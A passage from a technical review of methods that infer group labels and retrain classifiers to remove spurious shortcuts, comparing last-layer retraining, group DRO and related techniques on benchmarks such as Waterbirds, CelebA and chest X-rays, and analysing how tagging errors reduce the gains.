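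Calcification is also a questionable choice of shortcut, because some patterns of calcification are signs of breast cancer and a classifier that ignored them could miss cases. Ghosh and colleagues want clinicians to review the hypotheses before any retraining. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the full procedure still involves people.

In a separate test on RSNA, they replaced the sentences with metadata from the patient record and the image file. GPT-4o suggested age, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. Attributes like this need no tagger because the record already contains their values.

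LADDER also leads on photographs, but some of the baselines are weak. With a vision transformer on Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 53.1% for group DRO and 51.2% for ordinary training. Group DRO uses true group labels, which should help by more than 1.9 points, so its result probably reflects poor tuning. Last-layer retraining with true labels reached 76.2%, which makes it a fairer comparison.

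UrbanCars tests whether a method can correct two shortcuts at once. When both the background and the added object conflicted with the type of car, LADDER's accuracy was 3.8 points below its average. The gap was 5.8 points for Whac-A-Mole, which needs to know the shortcuts in advance, and 69.2 for ordinary training. However, LADDER's average was three points lower than Whac-A-Mole's, so despite the smaller gap, its accuracy on this worst group was also lower, at about 88.4% compared with about 89.4%.

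Language can also express relations that a list of objects would leave out. In one artificial dataset, 95% of the training images of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, while the boxes in the other class were in random positions. GPT-4o correctly proposed, based on captions that described the positions, that the classifier relied on the arrangement of the boxes.

### Real reports and generated ones

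On chest X-rays, real reports worked better than generated ones, both for finding the failing group and for worst-group accuracy after retraining. Ghosh and colleagues produced the generated reports with RaDialog and CheXagent, two models that write about chest X-rays. For photographs, descriptions from the general-purpose model LLaVA worked about as well as the usual captions.

The comparison between real and generated reports changes both the source of the text and how it is analyzed. With real reports, LADDER selects sentences by comparing correct and wrong predictions. With generated reports, GPT-4o receives descriptions of only the correctly classified images, so it may mistake common features of the disease for a shortcut. The lower scores could come from this difference as well as from poorer reports. A fairer test would apply the same sentence search to both kinds of text.

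The quality of generated text seems to matter on photographs. Replacing BLIP's captions with GPT-4o's raised worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. (The appendix contradicts the main table, giving 94.5% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on CelebA for GPT-4o.) The choice of language model for the hypotheses made less difference. All three models that Ghosh and colleagues tried on the chest X-rays identified chest tubes, although GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro led to better results on medical images. Generating hypotheses with GPT-4o for one classifier on each of the six datasets cost $2.51 in total.

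LADDER's results don't show how well group labels from patients' own reports would work. MIMIC-CXR pairs each X-ray with its report, so it would allow a direct comparison with labels from an image model. Researchers could extract drain labels from the reports, tag the same X-rays with the image model, and retrain once with each set. They could also combine the two, using the report when it clearly describes a drain and the image model otherwise. In either case, a radiologist would have to label the drains in the test set from the images rather than the reports.

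## Retraining only the last layer or the whole network

After inferring the groups, a developer can retrain the whole network, as Kim and colleagues did with B2T's groups, or keep the features fixed and fit only the final linear classifier, as Clarify and LADDER do. Fitting only the classifier needs fewer tagged examples and much less computing, but it works only if the network's features already contain the information that distinguishes the classes.

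### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the training set, without group labels.
2. Run it on held-out examples that have group labels, and record the vector $z$ that enters the last layer. For ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds and CelebA, this vector has 2,048 entries. Rescale each entry to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
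3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set $B$ by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, step 4 minimises

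$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because 532 images are far too few to determine 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting that Kirichenko and colleagues tune. They fit the layer on half of the held-out set, compare worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set. Averaging three fits raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.6%, from about 85% for a single fit.

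The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier work.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR, held-out examples | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR, training examples | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

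DFR performs about as well as group DRO on three datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI, although it uses group labels only for the validation set. On Waterbirds, part of its success comes from the validation set's even split of backgrounds, which gives DFR more waterbirds on land than the whole training set contains.

The third row uses a balanced subset of the training set in step 3. It is worse on every dataset, by 12 points on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the network has already fitted the minority examples it trained on, so the features of those examples differ from the features of new minority examples. When they left the minority groups out of the initial training and used them only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments. A developer who plans to retrain the last layer should therefore tag examples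 that the network wasn't trained on.

### Does ordinary training learn the relevant features?

DFR is based on the hypothesis that an ordinarily trained network learns to recognise both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual skewed data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, so both networks had learned almost everything they needed to recognise the birds.

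They also found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two kinds of evidence seem to stay largely separate until the last layer adds them up, which would explain why retraining only that layer is enough.

The hypothesis also held in a harder test with coloured digits. When colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and DFR raised it to 80.4%.

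Every network in the table above started from weights pretrained on a large dataset, which for images was ImageNet. In the same paper, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds without pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Most of the useful bird features therefore come from ImageNet, and the 4,795 skewed training images in Waterbirds are too few to learn them. On CelebA, which is much larger, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining, so ordinary training can learn the features if it has enough data.

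A shortcut that always predicts the label can also stop a network from learning a difficult feature. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or truck and trained a network to name the vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer identified the vehicle about as accurately as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4% (guessing would give 50%). When the digit matched 99% of the time, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

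A third limit is that refitting the last layer only partly corrects ImageNet classifiers' tendency to identify objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

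In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. The shortcut is a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, which appears in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They then fitted the last layer on 240 validation images, 60 per group. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

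| | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR improves worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group on which ordinary training did worst. After DFR, the group with the lowest accuracy is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. Under the usual definition, which takes the lowest group accuracy for each model, the gain is 13 points instead of 21.

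To see what the new layer relies on, Le and colleagues mapped where in the image individual features respond. DFR gave zero weight to 96% of the features, including some that responded mainly to patches. But it kept others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. New weights can only keep or drop both signals in such a feature. The researchers conclude that the model still relies on the shortcut despite its better accuracy.

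These maps are weak evidence by themselves because they come from selected examples and, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, may be inaccurate. A response to the patch also doesn't prove that the patch changed the prediction.

After DFR, the classifier may rely on a second shortcut, created by the researchers' own editing. In both classes, it is more accurate on images with patches than on those without. If it still took patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should be less accurate on malignant lesions with patches, but it is 12.8 points more accurate on them. All the patches on malignant lesions are pasted and all those on benign lesions are real, so the new layer may have learned to tell them apart. Testing on unedited images of malignant lesions with patches would settle this, but the dataset contains none.

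### How few group labels are enough

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much DFR depends on balanced groups. They started from a balanced set and replaced more and more of the worst group with members of the same class that fit the shortcut. On CelebA, the balanced set has 92 images from each group. When only 25% of the worst group is kept, the set has 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the other two groups unchanged.

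Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first 25% of worst-group data produced 67% of the total improvement over ordinary training. This is encouraging for inferred labels, although LaBonte and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test them. A tagger that put 69 women and 23 men into the "blond men" group would produce the same 92 images inside that group and the same 276 blond and dark-haired images outside it. A purity of 25% could therefore still give most of the benefit. However, LaBonte and colleagues replaced images at random, whereas a tagger makes its mistakes on particular kinds of images. Some of the improvement also comes from balancing the classes.

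The next table separates the two effects. In every row, only the last layer is retrained, either on half of the validation set or on examples selected from that half. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. CivilComments is the coarse version with four groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
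| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Balanced by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing by class does about as well as balancing by group, so inferring groups with a captioner and a tagger can add almost nothing. In the Waterbirds validation set, the backgrounds are already balanced within each class. Group labels add 13 points over class balancing on CelebA and six on MultiNLI.

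SELF, or selective last-layer finetuning, recovers most of that difference without group labels for training. It compares the trained network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. After someone provides class labels for these examples, sometimes as few as 20, SELF finetunes the existing last layer on them. The worst group makes up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out set. This selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, because choosing examples at random still gave 80.2% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

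SELF needs group labels to choose its settings. LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the labels they used for this is enough. On CelebA that is about 100 images. A random sample of that size would include about one blond man, so the choice would rest on very little evidence about the worst group.

### Why last-layer retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues also found an improvement they called a "free lunch". They held out 5% of the training set, trained on the rest with balanced classes, and refitted the last layer on the held-out part, again with balanced classes. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.9%, although the group proportions were equally skewed in both parts. It also rose on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell on MultiNLI. They couldn't explain the improvement.

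Two of them returned to the question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025). The paper's first hypothesis combined two known effects. In neural collapse, long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards the class average. The majority group dominates that average, which would bias the original last layer. New examples don't collapse in this way, so a layer fitted to held-out data might avoid the bias. Logistic regression would then move towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which theory links to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

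To look for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between the averages of the $K$ classes, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, and the measure approaches zero as the features collapse. It didn't approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values were similar for training and held-out data.

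The second part of the hypothesis also failed. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new layer's boundary was still far from the one that theory predicts. The distance from the boundary to a group's nearest correctly classified example also poorly predicted the group's test accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Last-layer retraining clearly beat ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. When it was less balanced, retraining made results worse. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' suspicion that full balancing is too drastic for that dataset.

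This largely explains the free lunch. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in their baseline by sampling rare classes more often, which harms whole-network training on CelebA and CivilComments. Most of the advantage disappears against the best class-balanced baseline. A few combinations of settings still beat every whole-network result by at least one standard deviation, but Hill and colleagues tried many combinations with three runs each, so these could be due to chance.

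Retraining only the last layer is therefore no better at removing shortcuts than retraining the whole network. The improvement comes from the balance of the data. When group labels are inferred, the improvement depends on the true balance, which may differ from the labeled balance because of the tagger's mistakes. Hill and colleagues leave open why ordinary training learns both kinds of features.

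### Choosing between them when labels are inferred

Last-layer retraining requires tags only for the held-out set. On CelebA, this means tagging 19,867 images instead of 162,770. The reduction matters most when a language model has to read every example. On CivilComments, asking about eight identities separately takes about 360,000 answers for the validation set, compared with 2.2 million for the training set.

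Rare groups reduce this advantage. If the Waterbirds validation set were as skewed as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, enough for a balanced subset of 56 images. At that rate, a developer would have to tag about 11,400 images, more than twice the size of the training set, to find 133 waterbirds on land, the number in the actual validation set.

Small subsets also make the result depend on which images they include. DFR's averaging reduces this dependence for the large groups, because each repetition draws different images from them. But every repetition uses all of the smallest group, so a wrongly tagged image there affects all ten fits. If the group has 14 images, each wrongly tagged image makes up 7% of it. Checking the small groups by hand is therefore especially worthwhile, and it takes only minutes.

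Balanced sampling from the full held-out set avoids discarding data, but results conflict on how well it works. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 67.7% worst-group accuracy with balanced sampling and 88.3% with balanced subsets, while LaBonte and colleagues got 87.0% and 88.1%. The gap between the two balanced-sampling results suggests that how each team trained the layer matters more than the sampling.

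With either option, the classifier predicts classes and the tags only determine the weight of each training image, so it doesn't memorise the inferred groups. A large network can still memorise the images that the tags emphasise, including those that don't belong in the group. A last layer has far fewer parameters, but with 2,048 features and a few hundred images it can also fit every example, so it still needs the penalty. Both kinds of retraining can also fit errors in the class labels, which can occur in radiology.

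Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. For DFR, the developer runs the trained network once over the held-out images, stores the features and fits some logistic regressions. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics card. Group DRO retrains the whole network for every setting, and Kim and colleagues tried eight settings for B2T.

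A direct test of how the choice of layers affects accuracy would fix one set of inferred labels and vary only which layers the developer retrains. Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test with true labels, using the balanced validation images. The first four rows below reset the named layers and train them from scratch, and the last row starts from ImageNet weights. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

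| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3 | 84.4 |

With a few hundred images, retraining more layers makes the result worse. This doesn't show what would happen if the developer tagged the whole training set and retrained the whole network on it.

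Spread Spurious Attribute, an earlier method, is a closer comparison for that case because it starts from the same group-labelled validation set as DFR. It uses those labels to infer groups for the training set, then retrains the whole network with a form of group DRO. It reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR is ahead by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, behind by 1.5 on CelebA and 1.9 on MultiNLI, and level on CivilComments. Neither method is consistently better, but DFR needs much less compute, so it is a sensible first choice for a developer who can label a small sample.

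Results for groups inferred from descriptions are harder to compare. B2T reached 90.7% on Waterbirds by retraining the whole network, while the average Clarify participant reached 69.8% by retraining only the last layer. But Clarify also used frozen CLIP features, a different loss and different descriptions, and it split only one class into groups, so the 21-point gap is weak evidence about which layers to retrain.

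### Retraining on sentences instead of images

If CLIP places images and texts in one space, a developer can train the last layer on sentences instead of images. Nobody has to label the group of a sentence such as "A photo of a man with blond hair", because it is written to describe that group, and the developer can write the same number of sentences for every group. Zhang and colleagues showed with DrML (2023) that texts can be used to diagnose and repair a classifier built on CLIP's features, but the method needs a list of candidate attributes in advance. Hill and colleagues also count TLDR, a text-based method by Park, Jeong and Moon (2025), as last-layer retraining.

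Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, extended the idea to networks that don't use CLIP. Their system, LaVMD, trains a small adapter $T$ that converts CLIP's vector for an image, $h_v(x)$, into the features $f(x)$ that the faulty network computes for the same image:

$$\min_T \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left\lVert f(x) - T(h_v(x)) \right\rVert$$

Training the adapter requires images but no labels. The adapter can then take CLIP's vector for a sentence instead of an image, and the network's own last layer classifies the adapter's output. A language model suggests attributes, and LaVMD looks for those that make the classifier fail on sentences naming both the class and the attribute. It then continues training the last layer on sentences.

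All this assumes that a sentence and a matching image have similar vectors. CLIP's training only makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, and in practice images and texts occupy separate regions of the space. A boundary that separates sentences about waterbirds from sentences about landbirds may therefore lie in the wrong place for photographs.

LaVMD subtracts the average text vector from every text vector and the average image vector from every image vector, which removes a constant offset between the text and image regions. The subtraction can also introduce an error. Most CelebA images show people without blond hair, so their average vector differs from that of a balanced set of sentences even without an offset.

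Jiang, Wang and colleagues compared each group's accuracy on sentences with the original network's accuracy on images. With a two-layer adapter on CelebA, centring reduced the average difference from 20.4 to 3.6 points. But across three datasets and two adapter sizes, it reduced the difference in only two of six cases and slightly increased it in the other four. With a purely linear adapter, the difference was 29 to 65 points even with centring.

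The table shows worst-group/average accuracy, in percent, after repairing a ResNet-18. The methods in the last three rows retrain the last layer on validation images.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40.0 / 81.4 | 35.6 / 95.7 |
| Sentences only | 73.7 / 88.2 | 81.6 / 85.4 |
| Images, ordinary training | 81.3 / 89.0 | 85.5 / 90.6 |
| Images, group DRO | 77.9 / 89.3 | 86.7 / 90.4 |
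| Images, balanced subset | 81.2 / 85.4 | 77.8 / 92.3 |

Retraining on sentences achieves 82% of the best gain in worst-group accuracy from images on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA, but it lowers average accuracy on CelebA by ten points. For each repaired classifier, Jiang, Wang and colleagues kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, a selection that requires images with group labels. This selection may also explain why ordinary training on CelebA's skewed validation images reached 85.5% in their experiments, while LaBonte and colleagues got 41.9% without balancing.

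The approach is most attractive when the held-out set contains no minority images. Jiang, Wang and colleagues removed all minority images from the Waterbirds validation set and tested whether LaVMD could still find attributes that identify the failing groups. On average, 95% of the ten test images that best matched the relevant attribute belonged to the right group, the same as before the removal. For Domino, which needs examples of failures, the figure fell from 100% to 75%; random choice would give 50%.

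## How errors in the inferred labels reduce the gain

Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining works by making the data more balanced. When the group labels come from a tagger, the developer balances the inferred groups, but the true groups remain uneven. The remaining imbalance depends only on the minority's share of its class, the proportion of minority examples the tagger misses, and the proportion of majority examples it wrongly adds to the minority group.

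### Purity and the weight on the true minority

Call these numbers $m$, $a$ and $b$. The purity $\pi$ of the inferred minority group, and the share $r$ of true minority examples left in the inferred majority group, are

$$\pi = \frac{m(1-a)}{m(1-a) + (1-m)b}, \qquad r = \frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)(1-b)}$$

In each Waterbirds class, the minority group makes up about 5% of the training images, so if a tagger mislabels a random 5% of images, about half of the images it assigns to the minority group actually belong to the majority.

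Reweighting and balanced sampling give each inferred group half of the class's total weight. The true minority then gets $(\pi + r)/2$ of that weight instead of the intended half. The table shows this share, in percent, for a 5% minority.

| Tagging errors | Purity | Minority share of inferred majority | Weight on true minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 84 | 0.05 | 42 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.3 | 25 |
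| 10 | 32 | 0.6 | 16 |

Ordinary training gives the minority 5% of the weight, so even the last row is a threefold increase.

False positives from the majority cause nearly all of the loss, because the majority is 19 times as large. If the tagger misses 30% of the minority and wrongly includes 1% of the majority, purity is 79% and the minority gets 40% of the weight. If the two rates are swapped, purity falls to 15% and the minority gets 7%. Misses alone don't reduce the minority's weight, but they concentrate it on fewer images, which a network can memorise more easily.

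Purity drops to one half when the false positive rate is about as large as the minority's share of the class. For example, if the minority makes up 1% of the class, a tagger that is right 99% of the time produces an inferred minority group in which only half the examples belong.

This conflicts with Kumar's conclusion, from a single run, that flagging too many images does less harm than missing minority images. But the calculation covers only total weight, and a wider variety of minority images may make up for some loss of purity.

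A developer could raise purity by leaving doubtful examples unlabeled, but missing labels can also lower minority accuracy. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), minority accuracy under group DRO kept rising as more of the training examples received group labels.

### From weight to accuracy

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, work out how much the lower weight reduces accuracy. They flip each attribute label with probability $p$, keep the class labels unchanged and fit a linear last layer with squared loss. They first prove that, with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting minimise the same objective and so give the same classifier.

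Their main theorem also requires that the two classes be equally large, that their minority groups be equally large, and that the features of every group have the same symmetric spread, as in bell curves of the same shape. Changing the class must shift the features by the same amount whatever the attribute. Once the features are rescaled by their spread, this shift must also be perpendicular to the shift caused by changing the attribute.

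Let $d$ be the distance between the classes and $s$ the distance between the attribute values, both in standard deviations, and let $u$ be the true minority's share of the weight in its class. For normally distributed features, worst-group accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d^2 - c\,s^2}{2\sqrt{d^2 + c^2 s^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 2u}{1 + u(1-u)\,s^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute. The paper also prints this formula with a different denominator, but the proof leads to the one above. With perfect labels, $u$ is one half and $c$ is zero. With random errors, $u$ takes the values in the last column of the table above. As $p$ approaches one half, the tags become random, $u$ falls to the minority's original share, and the classifier does no better than with ordinary training.

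Errors in the inferred labels reduce the accuracy gain by a smaller proportion than they reduce the minority's weight. With a 5% minority and both distances set to 3, worst-group accuracy is 68% with ordinary training and 93% with true labels. When 1%, 5% and 10% of the inferred labels are wrong, it is 92%, 89% and 84%. At 10%, the minority loses two-thirds of its intended weight, but the classifier keeps 64% of the gain. It keeps less if the attribute is easier to detect than the class. With $d = 2$ and $s = 4$, it keeps only 53% at the same error rate.

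### Flipping group labels on the benchmarks

Stromberg and colleagues then flipped up to 20% of the attribute labels in five datasets and retrained the last layer on half of each validation set. They averaged the results over ten random choices of which labels to flip, with ten training runs for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with subsampling before the slash and reweighting after it. The methods in the last two columns don't train on the group labels, so the flipped labels don't affect them. One subsamples by class only, and the other is RAD, which the same paper introduces.

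| | 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Class only | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 82.6 | 83.0 / 82.4 | 78.8 / 78.7 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 / 74.3 | 68.0 / 69.2 | 65.9 / 66.2 | 65.3 / 65.9 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Coloured digits | 95.7 / 95.2 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 94.3 / 94.0 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Waterbirds | 92.1 / 90.9 | 91.7 / 91.0 | 92.1 / 91.0 | 92.4 / 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 |
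| CivilComments | 80.7 / 81.1 | 80.4 / 81.0 | 81.1 / 80.9 | 81.3 / 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Label errors reduce the gain most on MultiNLI. With 5% of the labels wrong, subsampling by group keeps only about a third of its advantage over subsampling by class, compared with more than four-fifths on CelebA. This is probably partly because the minority group is rarer in MultiNLI. In the validation sets, entailments with negation make up 2.2% of their class, while blond men make up 6.0% of theirs. At a 5% error rate, only 30% of the examples labeled as entailments with negation would therefore belong to that group, compared with 55% of those labeled as blond men.

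On Waterbirds, wrong labels make almost no difference, but only because the validation set already splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, so balancing it by random tags would leave it just as balanced. A developer whose held-out images are as skewed as the training set shouldn't expect the same result. CivilComments is also fairly balanced by attribute, and subsampling by class alone works as well there as using perfect group labels.

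### Ignoring the group labels

RAD, short for regularized annotation of domains, replaces the tagger with a deliberately poor classifier. Stromberg and colleagues fit a linear classifier to the network's features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, so that it uses only a few features, which they expect to be the ones that detect the shortcut. They treat every example this classifier gets wrong as a minority example. They then train a second linear classifier on all the examples, with extra weight on those errors, and use it as the network's last layer.

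Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the type of penalty used in the first step. With a squared penalty, it fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

The paper reports that RAD outperforms methods with group labels on several datasets even when only 5% of those labels are wrong. The table only partly supports this claim. At 5%, RAD beats both subsampling and reweighting only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it already led with perfect labels. At the same error rate, it beats only reweighting on CelebA and only subsampling on MultiNLI. It first beats both methods at 10% on these two datasets and at 15% on the coloured digits.

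The exact error rate at which RAD overtakes subsampling is uncertain. In a separate set of CelebA runs in the appendix, subsampling reached 81.6% with 5% of the labels wrong and 76.4% with 10% wrong, so RAD would already be ahead at 5%. At 10%, the two sets of runs differ by 6.6 points, which is more than the gap between the two methods.

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that developers who doubt their group labels are safest ignoring them. But their experiments tune every method on the other half of the validation set, which has true group labels (for nearly 10,000 faces on CelebA). RAD relies on this half more than the other methods do because it has three settings to tune instead of one. A developer with so many true labels could fit the last layer to them directly, without RAD or a tagger.

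RAD is also not clearly better than SELF. Both reached 83.5% on CelebA. On CivilComments, SELF reached only 60.6% in these tests, which used a version that selects misclassified examples. LaBonte and colleagues got 79.1% with the version that compares two copies of the network.

Another weakness of methods that look for the minority among a classifier's errors is that examples with wrong class labels also look like errors. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that Just Train Twice mainly upweights mislabelled examples and memorises them. In *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), the method did poorly on MultiNLI even when few class labels were wrong. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage methods like theirs have this problem. A tagger working from a description has an advantage because it doesn't select examples for being misclassified.

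### Why group DRO can compensate for random errors

Group DRO can make up for some of the tagger's mistakes because it can keep raising the weight of the inferred minority group while that group's loss is higher than the other groups'. Reweighting instead fixes each inferred group's weight in advance.

Suppose the errors are random given the true group, so that every waterbird on water has the same chance of a wrong tag. On average, the wrongly tagged images are then just as difficult as the rest of their true group. If $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\text{maj}}$ are the average losses of the true groups in a class, the losses of the inferred groups are mixtures of the two:

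$$L'_{\min} = \pi L_{\min} + (1-\pi)L_{\text{maj}}, \qquad L'_{\text{maj}} = r L_{\min} + (1-r)L_{\text{maj}}$$

If group DRO puts a share $q$ of the class's weight on the inferred minority group, the true minority gets

$$w = r + q(\pi - r)$$

This ranges from $r$ to $\pi$ as $q$ goes from zero to one. Within the class, group DRO on the inferred groups is therefore the same as group DRO on the true groups with a restricted weight:

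$$\min_\theta \max_{r \le w \le \pi} \; w L_{\min} + (1-w) L_{\text{maj}}$$

With true labels, $w$ can take any value from zero to one. Let $w^*$ be the minority's weight at the ideal solution. If the losses are convex and $w^*$ lies between $r$ and $\pi$, the ideal solution also solves the restricted problem. When $w^*$ is strictly between zero and one, the two true groups have equal losses at that solution. Any mixture of them has the same loss, so the inferred groups also have equal losses and their weights stop changing.

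For example, suppose $w^*$ is 40%. With 5% tagging errors, reweighting gives the true minority 25% of the class's weight, but group DRO can reach 40% by putting 80% on the inferred minority group. With 10% errors, the purity is 32%, so group DRO can't reach 40%. It then puts all the weight on the inferred minority group, which gives the true minority twice as much as reweighting does.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, though, and they still need regularisation or early stopping for the weights to have much effect. Stromberg and colleagues didn't test group DRO, so their results don't show how much of this theoretical advantage remains in practice.

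### Errors that depend on the image

Real taggers make mistakes on particular kinds of examples, so the average losses of the inferred groups are no longer mixtures of the true groups' average losses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 non-toxic comments mention a certain identity. A tagger finds 35 of them but misses the 15 that use a slang term it doesn't recognize, and the classifier has learned to treat that term as toxic.

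Suppose retraining has reduced the loss to 0.2 on the 35 tagged comments and on the 950 that don't mention the identity, but the loss on the 15 missed comments is still 3. The average loss is 0.20 in the inferred minority group and 0.24 in the other group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. But the average loss over all 50 comments that mention the identity is 1.04. If the tagger had missed 15 comments at random, their loss would have been about the same on average as that of the comments it found, so a high loss in the true minority would also have appeared in the inferred minority group.

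Other errors of this kind may do little harm. For example, when a waterbird is on a lake with a wooded shore, CLIP may tag the background as land, and the original classifier may make the same mistake and call the bird a landbird. The tag is wrong, but giving the image more weight still trains the classifier not to treat trees as evidence of a landbird.

This might help explain why Jiang and colleagues lost so little accuracy on Waterbirds with CLIP's tags, even though at most 16% of the images in one inferred minority group belonged there. If errors on that scale were random, equal weights on the inferred groups would give the true minority about 8% of its class's weight, hardly more than in ordinary training. But their method also gives extra weight to groups on which the classifier does badly, which could also explain the small loss.

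Wrong class labels are particularly harmful to group DRO because it focuses training on the group with the highest loss, whatever the cause. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports an experiment with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, in which 20% of the class labels in one of the large groups were flipped. The model was too simple to memorise the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed highest and group DRO trained on it alone, neglecting the correctly labelled minority group. Something similar could happen if a description picks out mislabelled images, such as the bees labelled as flies in ImageNet.

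### Correcting one shortcut when there are two

A description can also cover only one of several spurious attributes, even if the tagger applies it perfectly. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with a dataset they built, UrbanCars. Each image shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck, pasted onto an urban or country background with an added urban or country object.

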